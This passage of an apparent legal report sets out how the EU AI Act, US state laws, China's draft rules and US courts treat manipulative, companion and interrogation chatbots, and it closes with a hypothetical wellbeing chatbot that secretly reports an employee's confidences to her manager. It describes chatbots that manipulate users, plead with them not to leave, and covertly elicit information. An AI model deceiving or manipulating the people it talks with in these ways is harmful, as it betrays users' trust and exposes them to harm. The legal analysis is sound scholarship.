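A chatbot could follow some of the principles more easily than a person could. It can ask open questions, and its operator can record every word. Recognising vulnerability is harder, because a text chatbot may not notice that a prisoner is ill, intoxicated or sleep-deprived. A chatbot also cannot guarantee safeguards by itself. It can tell someone about the right to a lawyer, but only the people running the detention centre can let the lawyer in. An automated interview that respected the principles would therefore need a trained person watching who could stop it.

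### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law aimed directly at manipulation by AI. It applies to companies and most public bodies. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July 2026. Article 5(1)(a) bans selling or using an AI system if several conditions are met together:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
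- Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

The last condition excludes much of the manipulation that researchers have measured. The shopping chatbot that promoted sponsored e-books distorted many decisions, but buying an unwanted e-book is hardly a significant harm. The same techniques could well meet the condition if they were used to promote a risky investment or a medicine.

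According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, which matters for chatbots that learn manipulative behaviour in training. A company might still argue that a technique is not "purposefully manipulative" unless someone intended it to manipulate, but the word "effect" in the next condition weakens that argument.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. The list does not include loneliness, so a lonely user would have to show that their isolation counted as a specific social situation under the Act, or rely on the first ban.

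Article 5(1)(f) also bans using AI to infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, the Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, such as a face or voice. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a chatbot that infers distress from typed words, but it might cover one that infers it from voice.

The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. It exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, so European police could still use undercover AI personas if national law allowed it. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act's general exceptions, such as national security, also apply to the banned practices. An intelligence agency's interrogation chatbot could therefore fall entirely outside the Act.

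### Lie detectors and the current dates

The Act classes lie detectors used at borders or in police stations as high-risk rather than banning them, so their makers must manage risks, keep records, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a system is high-risk if it scores a traveller's credibility during an officer's interview or analyses a visa applicant's voice for signs of lying, but not if it only transcribes or neutrally summarises the interview.

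The legal distinction is finer for software that compares a person's statements. A tool that highlights word-for-word differences between an asylum seeker's old and new accounts can avoid the high-risk duties, but not if it labels a difference as a credibility concern. This distinction is sensible because a discrepancy is not necessarily a lie. But an officer who sees twenty highlighted passages may become just as suspicious without a label.

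These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerability and inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Enforcement of those bans | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for lie detectors and for systems that monitor workers | 2 December 2027 |
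| High-risk duties for public authorities' systems already on the market by then | 2 August 2030 |

The last date gives agencies an awkward incentive to install systems early. A border agency that installs a lie detector in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply, as long as it does not significantly change the detector's design.

Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent. National authorities can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system, generally within 15 working days. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission can now demand documents and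 model access from companies that make general-purpose models.

Enforcement has started slowly. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. The European Commission's first review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), found that most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to change them. This was mainly because they had little experience of how the bans worked, so their view is weak evidence that the bans are adequate.

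In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the Replika chatbot, €5 million for breaking European privacy law, which predates Europe's AI rules. Among other failings, Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks. Privacy cases like this are easier to win because the regulator does not have to prove that a chatbot distorted anyone's decision.

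### Therapy and companion laws in the United States and China

American states have regulated particular kinds of chatbot. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

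Laws in New York and California focus on companion chatbots. New York's law covers systems that simulate a continuing human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. California's covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI in December 2025 that address manipulation much more directly. The draft would forbid providers from making psychological control or dependence a design goal, luring users into unreasonable decisions with "emotional traps", or coaxing confidential information out of them. Companion services would have to let users leave easily.

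| Law | Main duties | Penalty and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, in force since August 2025 | No AI therapy without a licensed professional | Up to $10,000 per violation, imposed by the state's professional regulator |
| New York, in force since November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; say that the chatbot is not human at the start and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general |
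| California, in force since January 2026 | Say that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; have a suicide protocol; remind known minors to take a break every three hours | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| China, draft of December 2025 | No emotional manipulation or extraction of secrets; remind users to pause after two hours; make leaving easy | Warnings and orders to correct faults, then suspension of the service |

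The two American companion laws would do little about the tactics that researchers found in companion apps. A chatbot can disclose that it is AI and still beg the user not to leave. An earlier version of California's bill would have restricted reward techniques that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that restriction. The labelling experiments showed that disclosure is also weak protection against persuasion. The suicide protocols are more valuable because they require companies to help users in danger.

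China's draft comes closest to banning covert elicitation by name. But terms such as "unreasonable decisions" are vague, and a government that dislikes criticism could use them against a chatbot that gives unwelcome advice. The ban on extracting secrets also seems intended to protect state information at least as much as users.

### How chat logs reach court

People who confide in a chatbot, even one that isn't malicious, create a written record that American courts can often obtain. Police can seize a phone or get a warrant for an account, and opponents in a civil lawsuit can demand relevant documents.

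The best-known ruling of 2026 came in February, when Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, decided United States v. Heppner. A businessman facing fraud charges had used Claude to prepare reports about his possible defence, and federal agents found them when they searched his home. He argued that attorney-client privilege protected the reports from prosecutors. Rakoff disagreed because Claude is not a lawyer, its privacy terms allowed Anthropic to disclose conversations to the authorities, and the businessman's lawyers had not told him to use it. He also held that sending the reports to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

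In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in Warner v. Gilbarco. The plaintiff, who was representing herself, had used ChatGPT to work on her case. The judge refused to make her hand over the conversations, treating the chatbot as a tool for preparing a lawsuit, like a word processor.

The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because the Michigan plaintiff was acting as her own lawyer and the rule that protected her covers preparation for a lawsuit. It would not help someone who told a companion chatbot about an affair or a drug habit.

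Courts can also order companies to hand over the logs of people who have nothing to do with a case. In January 2026 another federal judge in New York, Sidney Stein, upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for use in a copyright lawsuit. The publishers wanted to see whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

### Whether AI conversations should be privileged

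Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that conversations with AI should be protected like conversations with a doctor or lawyer. The US Supreme Court gave a good reason for such privileges in 1996, when it recognised one for psychotherapy. It reasoned that patients will not speak frankly if a court may hear what they said, so without the privilege much of the evidence would never exist anyway. People now tell chatbots things they would once have told a therapist, and some of them do not have a therapist.

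There are strong arguments against a legal privilege for conversations with chatbots. A privilege hides evidence, sometimes of serious crimes, and a general one would cover a billion people's conversations on every subject, including fraud. People also seem willing to confide in chatbots without a privilege, which weakens the claim that they need one to speak frankly. In return for their clients' privilege, therapists and lawyers must keep secrets, avoid conflicts of interest and answer to a professional body, whereas a chatbot's operator may have written its instructions to serve someone other than the user.

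A privilege for AI conversations could even protect a company whose chatbot manipulated a user. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and relied heavily on his ChatGPT conversations. If OpenAI had controlled the privilege, it could have tried to keep those conversations out of court. OpenAI also had its own interest in a privilege, since it was then fighting the publishers' demand for logs.

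A narrower privilege would avoid most of these problems. It could cover only services that offer health or emotional support, belong to the user alone, and apply only if the operator had accepted a duty of confidentiality. An operator that passed conversations to a user's employer would break that duty. The duty would probably protect more people than the privilege, because most users will never be in court, but any operator can read what they type.

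### The wellbeing chatbot against each rule

Suppose Dana's employer has its wellbeing chatbot send her manager a weekly report with names attached, without telling the staff. The manager then uses the chatbot to find out who leaked the safety records. The chatbot is text-only, openly identifies itself as an AI and makes no threats. The legal outcome depends heavily on where Dana works.

| Rule | Would it stop the employer? | Reason |
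|---|---|---|
| Right to silence (US and Canada) | No | A private employer is not the state |
| Convention Against Torture | No | No official is involved, and the suffering is unlikely to be severe |
| Méndez Principles | No | They guide officials and are not binding |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Probably | The hidden purpose is deceptive, and dismissal is a serious harm |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | Perhaps | Dana would need a disability or a specific social or economic situation |
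| EU ban on inferring emotions at work | Probably not | The chatbot reads text, not her face or voice |
| EU high-risk duties | Not before December 2027, and then only in part | They cover systems that monitor workers' behaviour, and staff must be told |
| EU duty to disclose AI | No | Dana knows that it is an AI |
| Illinois therapy law | Perhaps | It depends on whether the chatbot provides therapy |
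| California companion law | No | Even if it applies, it does not forbid reports to a manager |
| New York companion law | No | It excludes systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes |
| China's draft rules | Probably not | They cover services offered to the public |

The EU's manipulation ban fits Dana's case best, but she would still have to show that the deception led her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. That should be easy if she told the chatbot things about a colleague that she would never have told her manager, but harder if she had said the same things openly in the canteen. A case under European privacy law would be simpler. The company collected health information for one purpose and used it for another, and regulators rarely accept that employees consent freely when their employer asks.

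In Illinois, whether the company is breaking the law depends on how the chatbot behaves. If the chatbot treats Dana's insomnia and dread as a therapist would, the company may be breaking the law even if it never reads the conversations. If the chatbot offers only breathing exercises and general tips, the company can call it self-help, and the law does not restrict the reports. The company could therefore comply by making the chatbot less helpful while keeping the surveillance.

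The Americans with Disabilities Act, an older federal law, may help Dana more than any of the state chatbot laws. It restricts the medical questions employers can ask staff and requires them to keep information from voluntary health programmes confidential. A report telling her manager about her panic attacks would be hard to defend. But the Act would not cover what she said about the leak, because that is not medical information.

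Her position would also change if she worked for a public body in the United States. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that when police officers have to answer questions or lose their jobs, prosecutors cannot use the answers against them in a criminal trial. The same rule should apply if a government employer threatened to fire her for refusing to answer a chatbot's questions, though it would not necessarily save her job.

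If the company dismissed Dana, her lawyers could demand the transcripts and the system prompt, which might be the only proof of what the manager had asked the chatbot to do. The company's lawyers could use the same transcripts to show that she had admitted helping the journalist. If Dana held a privilege over the conversations, she could keep her own words out of the case, but she might waive that protection for all of them if her lawyers used some as evidence.
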